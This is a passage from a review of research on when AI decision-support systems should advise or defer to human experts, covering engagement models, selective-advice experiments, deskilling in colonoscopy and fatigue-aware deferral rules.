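After one redundant suggestion, it takes three useful ones to bring the human's engagement back above 0.8. If the program advises every time, her engagement drifts on average towards the share of decisions she would get wrong alone. Someone who is right 90% of the time on her own ends up accepting about one suggestion in ten.

The update rule also shows when silence pays. Suppose she would be right alone with probability α. Advising her now gains ψ · (1 − α), but on average it leaves her engagement lower by η · α · ψ than silence would. If the next decision is the last and she has only a 30% chance of getting it right alone, each unit of engagement is worth 0.7 there. With η at 0.3, advising now pays only if

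1 − α > 0.7 · 0.3 · α

which means α below about 83%. At α = 0.9 and ψ = 0.8, advice gains 0.08 now and loses 0.15 on the next decision. The program should stay silent, although its advice is never wrong and nobody has set a penalty for giving it.

### When planned timing helps in simulation

A real program could not measure engagement directly, so the one in the simulation estimates hers using only how familiar the situation is and whether each decision was right. It then plans several steps ahead before choosing.

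In an illustrative simulation of 100 decisions, the situation alternated every 20 steps between a familiar one, where the user was always right on her own, and an unfamiliar one, where she was right on her own 30% of the time. She made 91% of decisions correctly when the timing of advice was planned, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. Under constant advice, 20 redundant suggestions in a row reduced her engagement from 1 to below 0.001, so she ignored the first warnings when the situation changed. Constant advice still did fairly well because her engagement then recovered quickly, to about 0.58 on average after five difficult decisions.

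Steyvers and Mayer also ran a separate set of simulations in which the situation changed at random, with a 10% chance at each step. The lead over constant advice was smaller there, at 86.6% to 83.6%, with 65.1% for no advice. They then changed one setting at a time:

| Setting changed | Planned timing | Constant advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Right 80% of the time in familiar situations | 78.2% | 78.2% |
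| Right 70% of the time in familiar situations | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Engagement changes more slowly (η = 0.1) | 87.0% | 80.9% |
| Situation changes half the time | 77.1% | 76.9% |

When the user was right 70% or 80% of the time in familiar situations, the best plan was to advise at every step, so planned timing gained nothing. At 90%, planned timing was ahead again by about two points. These results agree with the 83% limit from the simpler calculation.

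It also gained almost nothing when the situation changed half the time. This is probably because the simulated program decides whether to advise before it sees the current situation, and at that rate of change the previous situation doesn't help predict the current one. By the model's equations, a program that saw the situation first would average about 89.5% at any rate of change by advising in unfamiliar situations and staying silent in familiar ones. Much of the value of good timing therefore depends on knowing in advance when the human will need help.

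Steyvers and Mayer did not test the model on people. The model assumes that a user who followed advice knows what she would have done without it, and that hearing she was right makes her less attentive, though a nervous junior doctor might welcome the confirmation. It also leaves out the loss of trust after a bad suggestion, because its advice is always correct.

### Selective advice with real people

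In the earlier experiment by Noti and Chen, people did respond differently to rarer advice. The 1,096 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each estimated how likely 50 criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. In every condition, participants first made each estimate alone. The selective system then showed them an algorithm's estimate only if it predicted that this estimate was more accurate than the participant's. It had learned to predict this from 6,250 estimates by 250 people in an earlier study.

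The score here is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. The last column shows how often participants adopted the algorithm's figure exactly, when they saw it and it differed from their own.

| When participants saw the algorithm's figure | Score | Adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | |
| At random | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Every time | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the system predicted it would help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
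| When it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72.3% |

Selective advice did significantly better than constant advice, while random advice did no better, so giving less advice was not enough by itself. The selective system showed the figure for 37% of defendants, so participants adopted it for at most about 27 in every 100 defendants, compared with at most 31 under constant advice. They changed their minds in cases where doing so helped more, not more often. No real system could achieve the result in the last row, because it uses the defendants' actual outcomes.

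Within the group that got random advice, participants who saw less of it were more likely to adopt it (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a *scarcity effect*. The trend is strong enough to explain the low 30.5% if it extends to constant advice, but that is a long extrapolation, because if the chance of advice was about one in three, how often participants saw it would typically have varied by only about seven percentage points. Noti and Chen say that their design cannot separate scarcity from other causes.

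The 2026 study *Should I stay or should I show?* applies a similar idea with a limit on how often the machine's prediction can be shown. Its rule estimates how much seeing the prediction would reduce the average person's chance of error on each case, and shows it where the reduction is largest and above zero. The cut-off works like the advice cost β. In recorded decisions about whether emails were fraudulent, people were correct about 79% of the time without the prediction and 76% when they always saw it, because it sometimes misled them. Using the rule to show it in at most 30% of cases gave about 81% accuracy.

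The team then ran two experiments with 545 participants. Each person classified either 20 emails or 20 noisy images, with 16 possible categories for the images. For half of the participants, the rule determined when support appeared, and the others asked for it, up to 6 or 14 times. Nobody got support on every item, so these experiments do not compare selective advice with constant advice.

| | Rule chooses | Participant chooses |
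|---|---|---|
| Images: correct answers | 80% | 77% |
| Images: answers that agree with the support | 91% | 93% |
| Emails: correct answers | 82% | 83% |
| Emails: answers that agree with the support | 85% | 96% |

The advantage on images was significant (p = 0.025), but accuracy on emails did not differ significantly. Participants agreed with the machine on emails less often when they had not asked for its view (p < 0.001). If they had always accepted the label the rule showed them, their accuracy on emails would have been 85%. The researchers suggest that people value help less when they did not choose it. But people who ask about an email are probably unsure of the answer, and that alone would make them agree with the machine more often.

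In both studies, one defendant or email has no effect on the next, so only the participant carries anything over between decisions. The experiments can show how people respond to the frequency or source of advice, but not whether it is worth risking an error today that would leave a patient sicker tomorrow. Both rules also optimize for the present case and do not withhold useful advice to protect later engagement, so their results do not test Steyvers and Mayer's strategy. Sessions of 20 or 50 decisions are also short compared with years on a ward.

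### Advice that stops people looking

Advice may change the clinician's behaviour within a single decision, before she has chosen a treatment. *Does AI Help or Harm?* gives an example with three kinds of patient who look alike at first:

| Patient | Share | Value of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | 3 |
| Mild | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |

Leaving a patient untreated has a value of 0. The clinician can examine patients to find out more, and she does so as far as the effort seems worthwhile to her. Without advice, her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average, and her effort amounts to 0.244.

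Now an AI system identifies every severe patient without error. Among the rest, two in three would be harmed by treatment. Telling them apart perfectly would gain 0.33 per patient but take effort worth 0.64, and in this model even a partial examination would take more effort than it gains. She therefore treats the severe patients and stops examining the others. The value of her decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.1 · 3 = 0.30, because she no longer finds any of the mild patients who would benefit. She is still better off, since her payoff after subtracting effort rises from 0.12 to 0.30. A designer who cares only about the patients should withhold the system's advice, even though it is always correct.

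The paper also gives the exact condition under which advice can do harm. Let G be the average quality of her final decision, as a function of what she believed before she began to look. Advice replaces one starting belief with several possible ones that average out to it. If G is convex, meaning that the average of G over the new beliefs is never less than G at the old one, no advice can lower the average quality. If G is not convex, some advice will lower it. G is always convex when the patient has only two possible conditions, so harm requires at least three.

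Up to a point, more precise advice can also be worse than less precise advice, because it may be good enough to stop a clinician from examining patients but not good enough to replace the examination. These results assume a perfectly rational person making a single decision, and the paper does not measure how often real clinicians are in this position. It recommends that hospitals evaluating an AI system record follow-up tests as well as final choices.

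### Skill after the support is gone

The best-known evidence that people lose skill after working with AI is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI detection system. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

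A comparison of two periods cannot show that the AI caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. The patients differed between the two periods in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Venet Osmani, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Another reaction published there mentions major changes to the endoscopy department midway through the study.

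*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The main measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
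| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they used the AI. Neither group had clearly gained or lost skill afterwards. The less experienced doctors' apparent lasting gain almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

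This does not refute the Polish result. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The AI also made no measurable difference to them while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. And the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had gone back to working alone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the effect matters most when a program advises on some cases and defers on others, since the Polish doctors did worse under those conditions.

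Experiments outside medicine have found that people who have just lost access to AI perform worse than people who never had it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people had AI help with reading comprehension problems and 83 did not. Everyone did the last three problems alone. The group that had been using AI solved 76% of them, compared with 89% for the other group, and also skipped more problems. A drop this soon after the help ends may reflect lower motivation as much as lost ability.

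*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) let people decide whether to ask for AI help with logic puzzles. In a later round without AI, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask, so the difference may not all be due to the AI. The study also found that people did worse alone than their performance with AI would have predicted. A hospital that judges its clinicians by their results with a program could likewise overestimate how well they would do without it.

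How people use AI help seems to matter. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI understood the code less well, especially if they used the AI passively. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback on people's own use of an assistant made them hand over less of the thinking, but did not make them better at working alone than people who had never had AI.

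### Advice that teaches

Advice can also improve the decisions people make without it. In Noti and Chen's experiment, participants made a first estimate before seeing any advice, so that estimate reflects what they had learned from earlier cases. It was at least as accurate as the algorithm's 52% of the time among people who never got advice, 58% with constant advice and 62% with selective advice. Over the session, this share rose significantly among people given selective advice but not among those given constant advice. As the selective-advice group improved, the system detected that they needed less help and advised them less often.

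Part of this learning was imitation. The algorithm never gave anyone a zero risk. People without advice did so in 10.5% of their estimates, and those estimates were more accurate than their others. People with selective advice still used zero 11% of the time, but those with constant advice almost stopped using it. They had adopted one of the algorithm's weaknesses in place of something they had been doing better. The learning improved first estimates only slightly when measured against what the defendants actually did.

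The form of the advice may matter as well as its frequency. In the charging game, broad advice left players better prepared than precise advice did once the advice stopped. In colonoscopy, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and that it improved faster among doctors who were already good at it. Pedersen and colleagues caution that ordinary practice could have affected the results, because the study ran for three years.

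### Experts who tire

People's performance also changes for reasons unrelated to advice. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If a classifier correctly cleared 78%, a system should pass these cases to the radiologist in the early morning and keep them in the late morning. A rule based on the radiologist's average for the whole morning would make the wrong choice for part of it.

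The researchers let the expert's accuracy vary over time. In one version, the system learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a session. In another, a neural network also uses whether the expert was right the last time the system could check. They tested both on image classification, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. A rule that ignored time got 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of images right, while the network got 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%.

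When the team replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, but with only 200 answers from each annotator, the smallest gain could have been chance. Two tests on chest X-rays and hate speech also favoured the new method. Both used simulated experts, and for the X-rays the team exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart.

Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Without feedback on the expert's answers, the network lost at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback became more useful when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but the system gets feedback only on cases it passes to her. If it stops passing cases to her when she is tired, it can't detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest passing her an occasional case to check.

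In these experiments, the expert tires at the same rate no matter how many cases she gets, so the system only has to track her condition. If each extra case tires her, the system also has to account for how deferring a case now will affect her accuracy later. Mou and colleagues cite another 2026 model, by Zhang and colleagues, in which accuracy depends on the total workload so far.

### Making the person part of the state

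To account for these effects, a deferral rule needs a larger state. Besides the patient's condition s, it has to include the clinician's condition h, which covers her skill, her engagement and perhaps her fatigue. The value of the machine's choice m, to advise or to defer, becomes

Q(s, h, m) = r(s, h, m) + Σ p(s′, h′ | s, h, m) · V(s′, h′)

The machine still picks the option with the higher value, but each option now affects the clinician's future state as well as the patient's.

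Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinician decides correctly 60% of the time alone and accepts correct advice 90% of the time. Giving her correct advice on the current case adds an expected 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.36 correct decisions. Suppose advising also leaves her unaided accuracy permanently 0.1 percentage points lower than deferring would, and she has 1,000 cases still to come. If the program will advise on all of them, her unaided accuracy affects only the 10% where she rejects the advice, so the expected later loss is 0.1 correct decisions and the program should advise. If the hospital is about to withdraw the program, the expected loss is 1 correct decision and the program should defer. If the same advice instead raised her unaided accuracy by 0.1 points, its total value before a withdrawal would be 1.36 correct decisions.

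How much a person's loss of skill matters depends on how often she will need that skill. A program will assign her skill a low value if its model treats the program as always available, always right and nearly always obeyed. The value should be higher if the program sometimes fails, or if she has to catch its mistakes.

The larger state also takes more data to learn. Ten levels of skill and ten of engagement would turn 20 patient conditions into 2,000 states. If a learner's data needs grow with the square of the number of states, as in the bound for UCB-AD, it would need 10,000 times as much data. The program also has to keep deferring on a few randomly chosen, low-risk mornings, because an estimate of her unaided skill made before the program was installed will go out of date.
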